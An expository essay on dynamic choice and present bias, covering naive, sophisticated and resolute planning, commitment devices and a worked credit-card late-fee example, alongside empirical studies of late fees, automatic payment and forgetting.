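# Can a rational agent bind its later selves to a plan?

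## Choosing at one time and choosing over time

Decision theory, which philosophers share with economists, developed around the single decision. An agent has options, beliefs about where each would lead and preferences among the results, and the rational option is the one that serves those preferences best. *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this a static problem and contrasts it with a sequential one, where a choice now leads to further choices later. Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with such series of choices made by one agent over time. Most projects of any size are sequential. A review of Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bachelor's degree, for which a student has to pick a subject and then keep at it through all the required courses.

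A series of choices can go wrong even when no single choice in it looks wrong. Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), describes a worker who wants a decent retirement but, each time she could save, prefers one more small treat before she starts, so she always plans to save and never does. Keeping to her plan would solve the problem, but on the next payday she again prefers the treat, and it is unclear why a rational person should then do what she planned instead of what she prefers. Philosophers disagree about this partly because they disagree about whether the standards of rationality apply to a person's conduct over months and years or to the person at each moment.

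### Requirements at a time and across time

A *time-slice* is an agent as it is at one moment, with the beliefs, preferences and options it has then. The worker on this payday and the worker on the next are different time-slices. "Earlier self" and "later self" are looser names for time-slices. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) uses the term without assuming that people literally consist of short-lived parts, and nothing below depends on that assumption.

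On a *preference-at-each-time theory*, a choice is rational if it best serves the preferences the agent has when choosing. Someone who wants soup tonight is rational to order it, even if yesterday she would have ordered fish. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2018), Thoma finds this assumption throughout rational choice theory, usually unstated and seldom defended.

A *synchronic requirement* of rationality governs how an agent's attitudes and choices fit together at one time. Suppose a man intends to be at work by nine, believes that only the 8:15 train will get him there, and intends to take the 8:45. We can tell that he is being irrational without knowing what he thought last week. A *diachronic requirement* governs how attitudes and choices fit together across times. "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" would be one, if it is a requirement at all.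 Doody (2019) points out in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that this rule is easily confused with a synchronic one, "follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday", which concerns only the agent's present state of mind. His test for a truly diachronic requirement is whether someone could break it without breaking any synchronic one.

In Doody's example, a woman pays a nickel to swap her banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back. She ends up with her original banana and ten cents less. Each swap may have suited what she wanted at the time, so it is hard to name a synchronic requirement that she broke, yet the pair of swaps looks foolish. Doody calls such a result diachronic misfortune. Here, the narrower term *diachronic loss* means a series of choices that leaves the agent worse off, by values it holds throughout, than another series open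 to it. The woman's swaps are a diachronic loss because she cared about her nickels the whole time.

Hedden denies that there are any basic diachronic requirements. His view, *time-slice rationality*, holds that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, and that when an agent works out how it ought to be at a given time, its beliefs about its own attitudes at other times count in the same way as its beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden's 2015 paper defends this for belief only, but the wording that Lenman quotes from Hedden's book in *Reasons without Humans* covers how a person rationally ought to be in general. The past can still matter indirectly on this view, since what someone thought yesterday can leave a memory that is part of her present state of mind. Thoma, in a later discussion of Andreou's work, reports that many decision theorists hold that the constraints of rationality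 apply only at a time.

### A choice in two steps

Ana has a job interview on Wednesday morning. On Monday a friend invites her to a dinner on Tuesday and wants an answer at once. If she accepts, she will face a second choice at ten on Tuesday night: go home or stay until two. She already knows that by then the dinner will have changed what she wants.

| Path | Result | Ana's ranking on Monday | Ana's ranking at ten on Tuesday |
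|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Dull evening, rested for the interview | Second | Third |
| Accept, leave at ten | Good dinner, rested for the interview | First | Second |
| Accept, stay until two | Long party, exhausted at the interview | Third | First |

On Tuesday, Ana reverses her Monday preference between leaving and staying. The usual explanation for such reversals is present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now. By Wednesday morning, she will again rank the two options as she did on Monday, and she will judge the night by that ranking.

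A *naive* chooser follows the plan that looks best now, without asking whether her later selves will keep to it. Naive Ana sees three paths on Monday, likes the middle one best and accepts. At ten she follows her new preference and stays. She ends up with the result she ranked last on Monday.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what her later selves will choose and does what is best now given that prediction. She works backwards from the last choice. At ten on Tuesday she would stay, so accepting amounts to staying until two. On Monday she ranks that below declining, so she declines. If she is unsure what she will prefer on Tuesday, she can give that preference a probability, as she would the weather. Suppose that on Monday the three results are worth 10 (dinner and rest), 6 (declining) and 0 (staying until two), and that she gives herself a chance *q* of leaving at ten. Accepting is then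 worth 10*q* and declining 6, so she should accept only if *q* is above 0.6. Thoma shows that an agent who serves her present preferences at every step, as a preference-at-each-time theory requires, and who is certain that she will go on doing so, has to choose in the sophisticated way.

A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if, when the time comes, she would prefer to abandon it. If Ana is resolute, she accepts, enjoys the dinner and goes home at ten, even though she would then rather stay.

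The table shows an awkward result for the sophisticated chooser. Ana ranks "accept, leave at ten" above "decline" on both Monday and Tuesday. By declining, she gets something that both selves think worse than a result within her reach, at least in the sense that only her own later choice stood in the way. Thoma describes such a refusal as a costly form of precommitment, because the agent gives something up to get what she could have had without sacrifice if she were able to resist temptation. Naive Ana's night is bad in a different way, since her Monday and Wednesday selves deplore it but the self who chose to stay got what she most wanted.

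*Dynamic consistency* means carrying out the plan one chose earlier, unless something unforeseen happens. Ana is not inconsistent if she goes home early because the kitchen has caught fire, or stays because the employer has called off the interview. Naive Ana was inconsistent because she abandoned her plan when nothing unforeseen had happened. The sophisticated and resolute choosers both do what they planned, but the sophisticated chooser does so because she adopts only plans she expects to want to carry out, while the resolute chooser carries out her plan whether she wants to or not. Requiring dynamic consistency therefore does not by itself settle which of them is right.

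Many theorists side with the sophisticated chooser because they doubt that resolute choice makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson ask what it would mean to choose against one's preferences for the sake of an old plan. If Ana goes home because she cares about keeping her resolutions, that concern belongs in the description of the results, and once it is included, she prefers going home. They suspect that defenders of resolute choice have in mind a different problem, in which Ana is no longer free to choose at ten o'clock on Tuesday. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, instead uses "preference" to mean a person's comparative evaluation of the options. A choice may reveal such an evaluation, but it may also come from habit or from following through on a plan without deliberating again. In this sense of "preference", Ana can coherently leave even though she judges that staying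 would be better. This doesn't settle whether leaving would be rational, but Edward McClennen, a philosopher who did much to develop the idea of resolute choice, argued that it can be.

People in the laboratory do not behave much as theorists recommend. Hey and Lotito, in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, sorted experimental subjects into the three types using both their decisions and their evaluations. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. In a tree like Ana's, naive and resolute agents make the same first move, so Monday's answer alone would not distinguish them.

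### Ways to bind a later self

*Binding* a later self means making it keep to a plan, and there are three ways to do it.

One way to bind a later self is to remove its options. Ana could arrange for the host to make her leave at ten, whatever she says then. Another way is to change the later self's payoffs so that leaving the plan is no longer worthwhile. Ana could give a friend $300 on Monday and get it back only if she is home by half past ten. Andreou's encyclopedia entry has a more ordinary example, a workplace scheme that pays part of each salary into a retirement fund, penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. A *commitment device* is an outside arrangement that removes a later self's options or makes some of them less attractive.

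The remaining way is to decide, and do nothing else. Ana resolves on Monday to leave at ten. She tells nobody and stakes nothing.

Nobody disputes that people can remove their own options or change their own payoffs, though a suitable device for doing so may not exist or may be hard to find. Andreou notes that a persistent procrastinator can also put off setting one up, just as she puts off the work. The philosophical dispute is about whether a decision can bind the agent without such a device. Andreou states the difficulty as a dilemma. If the agent will prefer the planned option anyway, a commitment to it seems redundant, and if she will prefer something else, keeping the commitment seems irrational. But McClennen, Michael Bratman and David Gauthier have argued, in different ways, that adopting a plan can affect what it is rational to do later even when it does not change the payoffs.

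A promise to a friend can keep someone saving for retirement if she hates to break promises, but it does so by changing her payoffs, since she would now feel guilty about spending the money. A private resolution can work the same way for a person who would despise herself for dropping it. So to test whether a decision can bind by itself, we have to suppose that Ana at ten o'clock has counted everything, including her self-respect, and still prefers to stay.

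If deciding on a plan is enough to bind her later selves, a rational agent has little use for penalties and locked doors, and commitment devices are only a remedy for people who are irrationally irresolute, a possibility Andreou describes. If it is not enough, the sophisticated chooser's precautions are the best a rational agent can manage, and she must accept their drawbacks.

### Three questions that run together

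"Can a rational agent bind its later selves?" combines three questions, one about ability, one about what rationality requires, and one about explanation. The answer to one may be yes while the answer to another is no.

An agent can plainly bind itself with a commitment device. Whether it can do so by a decision alone depends on whether someone can act against a preference that already takes everything into account. Andreou disagrees with Steele and Stefánsson on this point.

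Whether the later self is *rationally required* to comply is a question about "irrational" in its normative sense, in which an irrational person is making some kind of mistake. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024), separates this sense from the purely descriptive ones common in economics. If Ana goes home at ten out of sheer stubbornness, that shows she is able to, but not that staying would have been a mistake. The question arises mainly for bare decisions rather than commitment devices. Once the host has put her out, she has nothing left to comply with, and if $300 is enough to make her prefer going home, she should already go according to a preference-at-each-time theory. For bare decisions, Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that a resolution gives the person who makes it an additional reason to act, much as a promise does. The standard objection, known as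 bootstrapping, is that people could then make any action rational, however silly, simply by resolving to do it.

The question about explanation is whether a theory of choice at single moments can account for what an agent who persists over time does, and for people's judgements about it. Someone might deny that there are diachronic requirements and still need to explain why the woman with the banana looks foolish. Doody tries to explain this using two imaginary game shows.

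In the first of two game shows, the contestant knows that box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in B, but then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second show, the contestant knows only that the prize she prefers has a five-in-six chance of being in B. She puts the voucher in B, learns that the prize is in A, and takes A. Both contestants could have had the same holiday and the $50 if they had put the voucher in A, but the first seems irrational and the second merely unlucky.

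Yet each of the first contestant's choices is hard to fault on its own. Let *p* be the probability she assigns, in the first round, to switching to skiing. A voucher in A pays off if she switches and a voucher in B pays off if she doesn't, so putting it in B is reasonable as long as *p* is no more than one half. Taking the skiing holiday was also reasonable once she preferred it by enough to give up $50.

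Doody's explanation is that people have a standing desire to tell a flattering yet plausible story about themselves. The first contestant could have taken box B and passed for someone who knows her own mind. The second could not have done so, because the audience knew about the die as well. A person who has that desire and fails to act on it, without a stronger reason not to, is choosing badly by what she cares about at that moment, so a synchronic requirement is enough to explain why she seems irrational. The account relies on a fact about human psychology, and Doody acknowledges that an agent who by stipulation cares only about money can look just as irrational. He replies that intuitions about such agents deserve less trust, so the explanation is more convincing for people than for rational agents in general.

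## The late fee: a loss made of reasonable choices

Ruth has a credit card and enough money to pay it off. Every month she has to log in, check the charges and approve the payment before the due date, but she always leaves it too late and pays a fee. When talking about next month's bill, she says she would rather do the chore than pay the fee.

Ruth is a made-up example with simple numbers. She behaves the same way all year, while the real cardholders in *Learning in the Credit Card Market* seem to learn from a fee and later forget. The closest published case is the economist George Akerlof's 1991 account of his own failure to send a package, which *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells. Sending the package would take a lot of effort once, and each day of delay was a small loss to him. Each morning something else seemed more pressing, so he resolved to send it the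 next day. This went on for months, until a friend offered to include the package in a larger shipment.

### The extra weight of now

People often change their minds about an unpleasant job as it gets close. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, they suggest, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On April 1, most people would put the work off, even though it would then take an hour longer.

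Economists usually model this with a formula that Phelps and Pollak devised in 1968 for altruism between generations, and that Laibson later applied to conflicts within one person. At time *t*, the agent values a series of good and bad months as

*U* = *u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + δ³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …)

Here *u* is how good or bad a month is when it comes. Ordinary discounting, δ, shrinks the value of each further month by the same proportion. Present bias, β, applies once to every future month, and a smaller β means a stronger bias.

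Ruth has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so her only discounting comes from present bias. She counts a cost today in full and any later cost at half. In February, the seven hours in April count as 3.5 and the eight hours count as 4. On April 1, the seven hours count as 7 and the eight hours still count as 4.

### Twelve separate bills

In the first version of the case, paying a bill on time takes effort that day, which Ruth counts as equal to a fee of 8. Paying late takes negligible effort but brings a fee of 10 the next month. On the due date, she halves the fee because it is in the future, compares 8 with 5, and pays late. A month earlier, the effort and the fee were both in the future, so she compared 4 with 5 and wanted to pay on time. The comparison was the same two months and six months before the due date.

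Over twelve months, she pays 120 in fees to avoid 96 in effort.

Impatience alone would not make Ruth change her mind in this way. Suppose she had no present bias and discounted only at a constant rate. On the due date she would compare 8 with 10δ. Looking ahead from *n* months earlier, she would compare 8δⁿ with 10δⁿ⁺¹, which is the same comparison with both sides multiplied by δⁿ. Whichever cost is smaller on the due date was therefore smaller all along. If δ is 0.9, she pays on time, as she always planned (8 against 9). Even if δ is 0.5, which makes her extremely impatient, she pays late as she always planned (8 against 5 on the due date, and 4 against 2.5 a month earlier).

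Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that constant-rate discounting is the only kind with this property, provided that the discount depends only on how far off a date is. He called it the harmony case. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 weighs the two years against each other. If she discounts at a constant rate, she gives them the same relative weight when 1957 arrives, so she confirms her plan.

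People can also give weight to a date for its own sake. Strotz might care about drinking champagne on September 26 because the day is near or because it is his birthday, and only the weight he gives to nearness changes as the day approaches. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends his result to agents whose whole pattern of discounting may change as time passes, and describes all the patterns under which they keep to their plans.

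Some apparent reversals are also harmless. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who likes an occasional glass of wine. She wants one today but not ten days from now, because she knows she will have had wine the day before. When day ten comes, she still won't want it, so she and her later self agree about that day. Ruth, by contrast, disagrees with her later self about the same bill.

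In this version, seeing the loss coming would not help Ruth. Sophisticated Ruth knows in month 1 that she will pay late in month 2, but paying the first bill on time would not change her options or preferences in month 2. Each month's choice is separate, and in each she compares 8 with 5. The only difference between her and naive Ruth is that naive Ruth doesn't expect the loss, and both end the year 120 down.

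Paying late every month is a loss by Ruth's own judgment in each month, so the claim doesn't depend on an outsider's view of what is good for her. In month 1, she gives that day's effort full weight and later effort and fees half weight, so twelve punctual payments weigh 8 + 11 × 4 = 52 and twelve late ones weigh 12 × 5 = 60. In each later month she would also prefer the punctual series, because in the late series the month begins with a fee of 10 for the previous bill. All the monthly selves would gain if all of them paid on time, though each would do better still if she alone paid late.

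Ahmed's *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018) shows how someone else could profit from preferences like these. His agent, Alice, expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she counts a Thursday unit as worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gladly gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close, and she counts a Thursday unit as worth only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit. She now gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday, so two trades she wanted have left her with 50 on each day instead of 60.

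Ahmed notes that Alice would accept both trades even if she foresaw them. As with Ruth's bills, refusing the first bad bargain would not stop the second. If Alice refused on Monday, she would still make Tuesday's trade and end up with 70 and 20. On Monday that is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86 to her, whereas 50 and 50 is worth 90.

### One chore that would end the fees

In the second version, Ruth always pays late unless she sets up automatic payment, which ends the fees. To set it up, she has to find documents, call the bank and fix an old mistake in her address, a one-time effort that counts as a loss of 54. Twelve bills are coming, and each one paid late brings a fee of 10 the following month. She loses 54 if she does the chore at once and 120 if she never does it.

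Naive Ruth compares doing the chore today, which weighs 54, with doing it next month. If she waits, she will pay one fee and then do the chore. Both are in the future, so they weigh half of 64, or 32, and she plans to do the chore next month. She makes the same comparison each month for six months and puts the chore off each time. In month 7, the six remaining fees weigh only 30, less than the 32 for waiting another month and then doing the chore, so she decides not to do it at all. From month 8 on, the remaining fees total 50 or less, so leaving the chore undone is sensible however she weights the future. She ends up paying the full 120.

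Sophisticated Ruth works backwards from the last month, asking at each point what will happen if she leaves the chore to her later selves.

| Month | Weight of doing it now | Weight of leaving it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54 | 5 (one fee) | Leave it |
| 11 | 54 | 10 (two fees) | Leave it |
| 4 to 10 | 54 | 15 to 45 (three to nine fees) | Leave it |
| 3 | 54 | 50 (ten fees) | Leave it |
| 2 | 54 | 55 (eleven fees) | Do it |
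| 1 | 54 | 32 (one fee, then the chore in month 2) | Leave it |

From month 3 on, none of her later selves would do the chore. In month 2, she must therefore either do it or pay eleven fees, and she narrowly prefers to do it. In month 1, she can safely wait because she knows she will do it in month 2. Her total loss is 64, which is 10 more than if she had acted at once but 56 less than naive Ruth's.

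A small change in the chore's cost can change the result. If the chore cost 56 instead of 54, the Ruth of month 2 would rather pay eleven fees, which weigh 55, than do it. The Ruth of month 1 could then no longer leave it to her, and since twelve fees weigh 60, she would do the chore herself. She would lose 56 in all, less than the 64 she loses when the chore costs 54. If the chore cost 61, however, even the Ruth of month 1 would rather never do it, and she would pay 120 in fees, as she would if she had no foresight.

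Ruth doesn't have to be wholly naive to lose a lot. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 2000) describes a partially naive agent, who knows that she will be biased towards the present but underestimates by how much. Suppose Ruth's β is 0.5 and she believes that it will be 0.55 from next month on. She predicts that in month 3 she will give the ten remaining fees a weight of 55 and do the chore, so she waits in months 1 and 2. But when month 3 comes, she gives the fees a weight of 50, as in the table, and never does the chore. Her error of 0.05 raises her loss from 64 to 120. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for any degree of naivety, there is some set of tasks on which the agent will procrastinate forever.

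The bias can be small too. Suppose β is 0.9, the monthly fee is 5, and the fees run for ten years. Naive Ruth compares doing the chore today, at 54, with doing it next month, at 0.9 × (54 + 5) = 53.1, and waits. She loses very little by each delay, but after ten years she has paid 600 to avoid a chore that costs 54. Sophisticated Ruth would accept a delay of one month but not two, because 0.9 × (54 + 10) = 57.6 is more than 54, so she loses 59 at most. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the cost of a one-off task is immediate, a slight present bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones.

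The two versions of Ruth's case differ in how much she can waste. When each bill is separate, she pays a fee only if half the fee matters less to her than the effort, so she never loses more than twice what she needed to. With the single chore there is no such limit, because she can put off the same 54 repeatedly. Kleinberg and Oren prove something similar for naive agents with any task that can be drawn as a network of steps with costs. If present bias makes such an agent incur a large multiple of the necessary cost, the network contains a long chain of postponements like Akerlof's.

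The total naive Ruth stands to save also doesn't affect her comparison. She weighs 54 against 32 whether the fees will run for one year or fifty. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude from this that people may procrastinate more when more is at stake. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 1 percent might move it at once to one that pays 6 percent, if that were her only alternative. Because it is her retirement money, she decides to do the job properly and look for 6.2 percent. That search takes more effort, so she keeps putting it off, and the money stays at 1 percent.

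Foresight can also make things worse. In another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone with β = 0.5 has a coupon to see one film on any of the next four Saturdays, and the films get better each week, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A naive person waits until the third week and then gives in, since 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated person foresees that she would do the same. In the second week she would therefore choose the second film, worth 5, over the third, worth half of 8. In the first week she foresees that as well, and since the second film is then worth only 2.5 to her, she uses the coupon at once on the worst film of the four. With immediate pleasures, an agent who expects to give in later has less reason to hold out now.

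Sophisticated Ruth's reasoning also depends on there being a last bill. Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes a professor who has to make a phone call and would always rather play a computer game first. If he expects never to call later, he should call now. But as he reaches for the phone, he reasons that someone about to call now would surely call later too, so he can safely keep playing. Once he goes back to the game, he no longer has any reason to expect a later call.

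According to Schwarz, causal decision theory, which assesses an act only by its effects, gives the professor no recommendation. Under evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act indicates about his later behaviour, he should call. Ruth avoids this circle because her months differ. She has eleven fees ahead of her in month 2 and ten in month 3, so she can work out what each self will do without looking at her own inclinations.

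### What it would be worth to bind her

Suppose that in month 0, before the first bill, someone offers to make sure that Ruth pays all twelve bills on time. Every cost is still in the future, so twelve punctual payments weigh 48 and twelve late ones weigh 60. If she foresees that she would otherwise pay late each time, she should be willing to give up to 12 immediately for the arrangement. The same arrangement for a single bill, made a month ahead, would be worth 1.

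With the single chore, sophisticated Ruth gains less from being bound. In month 0, she expects to do the chore in month 2, when it weighs half of 64, or 32. If she were bound to do it in month 1, it would weigh 27, so being bound is worth 5 to her. By month 1 it is worth nothing, because she then wants to wait until month 2.

Naive Ruth would not pay for either arrangement, because in month 0 she believes she will pay every bill on time, or do the chore in month 1, without any help. In the second version she is about to lose 120, which weighs 60 in month 0, so being bound would actually be worth 33 to her. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that commitment devices never change the behaviour of wholly naive agents in their model, as long as people don't bind themselves when they see no benefit.

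The evidence doesn't always fit this explanation of why people refuse useful help. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports that few pawnshop borrowers chose a structured payment plan, although the structure helped even those who wouldn't have chosen it. We would expect this if most of them were naive. But if that were the explanation, the borrowers whom a survey classed as present-biased should also have benefited more than the others, and they did not. The survey measure was rough, and it could not separate naive borrowers from sophisticated ones.

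### Whether anything has gone wrong

A theory that tests each choice only against the agent's preferences at the time explains every one of Ruth's late payments. On each due date the effort weighed 8 and the fee weighed 5, so she preferred to pay late. The theory also explains why she wanted something else a month earlier, and why she might have paid to be bound. But it seems to leave out any fault in the series, because all twelve choices pass its test and it has no test for the twelve together.

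Paul, unlike Ruth, dislikes paying bills so much that he rates the unpleasantness of doing it on time at 12. On the due date he compares 12 with 5, and a month ahead he compares 6 with 5. He therefore prefers to pay late whenever he thinks about it, and over the year he pays 120 in fees to avoid unpleasantness he rates at 144. Nothing has gone wrong for Paul, who has bought convenience twelve times at a price he finds fair, like someone who pays to park near the door. His bank statements look the same as Ruth's, and if we judge each payment only by the person's preferences at the time, we must reach the same verdict on both of them every month.

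The line is harder to draw for a one-off chore. If automatic payment cost 130 to set up, skipping it would be right from every standpoint. If it cost 61, the Ruth of month 0 would want it done, but every Ruth from month 1 on would rather skip it. O'Donoghue and Rabin do not count this second case as procrastination, because they reserve the word for tasks that the agent would rather do now than never.

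They still need a standpoint from which to judge that an agent has harmed herself, and they usually take the long-run one, that of a person who has no decision to make today and weighs all later periods equally. Other economists object to favouring one standpoint, and call one series worse than another only if no self prefers it and at least one prefers the other. Asheim uses a test of this kind and concludes that, in cases of procrastination, partial naivety makes people worse off. Naive Ruth's year without the chore counts as worse even on this stricter test, since the Ruth of month 1 would rather have done the chore that day (54) than never (60). Sophisticated Ruth's delay to month 2 does not, because the Ruth of month 1 got the date she liked best, so her extra 10 counts as a loss only from the long-run standpoint.

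Someone who thinks that all requirements of rationality are synchronic can find a fault in naive Ruth without looking at the whole year. By month 5 she has broken the same resolution four times, yet she still believes that she will do the chore next month. That belief goes against her evidence, so she is making a mistake at the time she holds it. The mistake is common, and O'Donoghue and Rabin remark that people can know they are always too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. But this reply doesn't work for the twelve separate bills, where sophisticated Ruth predicts her own behavior perfectly and still loses 24 more than she had to.

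Perhaps, then, the fault is in Ruth's preferences. At any one moment, a month's delay halves a cost in her eyes if it starts today and makes no difference if it starts later. This breaks the rule that delays of equal length should count equally, which Ahmed treats as a constraint on preferences at a single time. If rationality requires following this rule, Ruth breaks a synchronic requirement every month. However, a preference-at-each-time theory that takes preferences as given would have to add the rule, and the argument for it comes from the losses people suffer over time when they break it.

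Some people also break the rule and lose nothing. Suppose that in March Ruth gives every later month half weight and then keeps those weights as time passes, so that in April she still counts April and May equally. She broke the rule in March, but in April she compares 4 with 5 and pays on time, as she had planned. In the original case, Ruth loses because the same bias starts afresh every month, which you can't tell from her preferences in any single month.

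Strotz and Ahmed judge such a person differently. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account. He thought it irrational to follow an old plan merely because it had once been the best. By his standard, sophisticated Ruth has made no mistake if nobody offers her a way to bind herself. Ahmed sees the plainly worse results of such preferences as a reason to call them irrational, though he is surer that they are inefficient.

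## Late fees on real credit cards

Ruth thinks about her bill every month and chooses to pay late. Someone who forgets the bill until after the due date pays the same fee, and so does someone who doesn't yet know the card charges one. Of the three, only Ruth pays the fee because of what she prefers on the due date.

### Three years of statements

*Learning in the Credit Card Market* uses monthly statements from January 2002 to December 2004 for about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank. Paying late cost $30 or $35 and could raise the interest rate. The researchers estimated how often customers paid late as their accounts aged, controlling for fixed differences between accounts, the calendar month, spending and credit scores. About 27 percent of new accounts incurred a late fee in a given month, compared with about 19 percent after a year and 7 percent after four years. Ruth's case has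 no such decline, because she compares 8 with 5 every time.

The researchers also compared customers who had paid a late fee in a given month with the average for accounts of the same age. One month after the fee, these customers were about 40 percent less likely than average to pay another. The gap then narrowed and had almost gone after a year. After two years, they were about 20 percent more likely than average to pay one, because habitual late payers are overrepresented among people who have paid a fee. If a fifth of customers never pay late and the rest are all equally prone to it, a customer who has paid a fee is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely as the average customer to incur another. This difference between customers exists from the first month, so the fee must initially reduce a customer's own chance of incurring another by more than 40 percent.

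The 2008 version of *Learning in the Credit Card Market* formally models how a fee's influence fades. Each fee adds to a stock of experience that makes the customer more likely to be attentive, and for late fees this stock shrinks by nearly 20 percent a month. A fee from a year ago therefore has about 0.8¹¹, or 9 percent, of the influence of one from last month.

Paying a late fee doesn't change the effort of paying the next bill or the size of the next fee. It can teach a customer that the fee exists, but people don't usually forget such a fact within months, while their attention does wander. In the month after a late fee, customers were especially likely to pay more than two weeks before the due date, as people might if they were afraid of forgetting to pay. Money trouble, moving house and abandoning the card did not explain the pattern. But the researchers had no record of what customers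 knew or noticed, and they call their findings suggestive correlations.

### Automatic payment

*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) studied about 243,000 cards that customers of five British issuers opened in 2013 and 2014. The late fee was £12, and every issuer offered free automatic payment. The share of cards charged a late fee fell here too, from 6 percent in the first month to 2.5 percent in month 23, but the decline came entirely from customers who switched to automatic payment.

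| Payment method | Share of cards | Estimated monthly chance of a late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic from the start | 14.4% | Close to zero throughout |
| Manual at first, automatic later | 21.4% | About 18% at first, zero after a few months |
| Manual throughout | 64.1% | About 7%, with no decline |

Customers who paid a first late fee and kept paying manually had about a 20 percent chance of another in each of the following months. They showed no sign of the temporary improvement seen in the American data. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the people who remembered better after a fee in the early 2000s, before automatic payment was common in the United States, might now switch to it instead. They concluded in their first draft that customers do not learn to avoid late fees. Referees objected that switching could itself count as learning, and they do not use the word in the published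 argument.

Lack of money does not explain most of these fees. Automatic payments failed for lack of funds in only about 0.08 percent of months, and customers who kept paying manually after a fee repaid more each month than those who switched to automatic payment (£260 against £185).

It is harder to say how many customers had forgotten. Gathergood and colleagues describe automatic payment as insurance against forgetting, but it also removes the monthly effort. Fees would have disappeared just as completely if everyone who switched had been like Ruth, who remembered every bill and put it off. The timing of the switch is more informative. Most people who switched after a late fee did so in the same month or soon afterwards, although switching would have been about as easy and useful a month earlier, so the fee seems to have changed what they noticed or what they expected of themselves.

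Customers who never switch to automatic payment look like naive Ruth with her one-off chore. Gathergood and colleagues see a hint of myopia in these customers' higher spending on things such as restaurants and clothes, but this is weak evidence, since people may just enjoy eating out. Some may also have a good reason to avoid automatic payment. Most people who use it set it to pay the minimum, and after customers switched, the average share of the balance they repaid fell from about 55 to 28 percent, which means they pay more interest.

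Forgetting and present bias can also make each other worse. In *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, Ericson argues that a reminder that is easy to set up limits how much a bad memory can harm a time-consistent person, but a present-biased person puts off setting it up. A better memory could even harm her, since she may do a task today only because she fears forgetting it tomorrow.

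### Keeping track as a cost

In *The Cost of Keeping Track*, Haushofer (2015) asks whether forgetting alone could look like present bias. In the model, people discount the future at a constant rate, but anything they leave for later carries an extra cost, *c*, which represents the risk of forgetting and paying a penalty, or the nuisance of keeping the task in mind.

Suppose a bill is 100, waiting two weeks reduces the weight of any cost by a tenth (so δ is 0.9), and *c* is 20. Paying now costs 100. Paying later would weigh 90 if there were nothing to keep track of, but with *c* it weighs 0.9 × (100 + 20) = 108, so the agent pays now. In general, she pays a bill of *x* at once if *c* exceeds *x*(1 − δ)/δ, which is about 11 here.

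An agent who knows how forgetful she is therefore pays early. An agent risks late fees only if she underestimates her forgetfulness. If she thinks that *c* is 5, she waits because waiting seems to weigh 94.5, when it actually weighs 108. Like naive Ruth, she misjudges her later self, but she is wrong about her memory rather than her patience.

The same cost can also make someone change her mind about money she is due to receive. Suppose she doesn't discount the future, *c* is still 20, and she can collect either 100 next week or 110 the week after. Today, choosing either payment means having to keep track of it, so she compares 80 with 90 and plans to wait. Next week she can collect the 100 immediately, so she compares 100 with 90 and takes the 100. Anyone who saw only her plan and her choice would conclude that she was present-biased. If she had bought a reminder for the later payment in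 advance, she would have compared 100 with 110 and waited.

Haushofer tested parts of this in Nairobi. In one experiment, 392 people could earn $13 by sending a free request by phone at a set time. Of those who had to send it within ten minutes, 94 percent did so. The figure was 75 percent for those who had to send it the next day, 48 percent for those who had to send it three weeks later, which was the lowest, and 65 percent at five weeks. Each group had only about 50 people, so some of this unevenness is probably chance. When the researchers called those who had failed, most said they had forgotten.

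Two smaller experiments let people choose when to act. In the first, 46 people could receive $13 two weeks later if they sent back $1.50, either that day or in a week. Thirty-five chose to send it that day. They may have feared that they would spend the money first, so Haushofer repeated the experiment with 50 people who had to send only a free request. Forty chose to send it the same day. This suggests that many people foresee that they might forget. It is weaker evidence about present bias, which has little effect when a task takes almost no effort.

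### Reminders and deadlines

The date on which someone pays is weak evidence of why they paid then. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2020), in *Online Appendices for Reminders Work, But for Whom?*, model a driver with a parking ticket who waits for a convenient day to pay. The effort of paying varies randomly from day to day, and she becomes more willing to pay on an inconvenient day as the deadline approaches. They first calculated when drivers would pay if the drivers had no present bias and never forgot. Adding either present bias or slow forgetting changed the pattern of payments, but they could almost restore the original pattern by changing their assumptions about how the daily effort varied.

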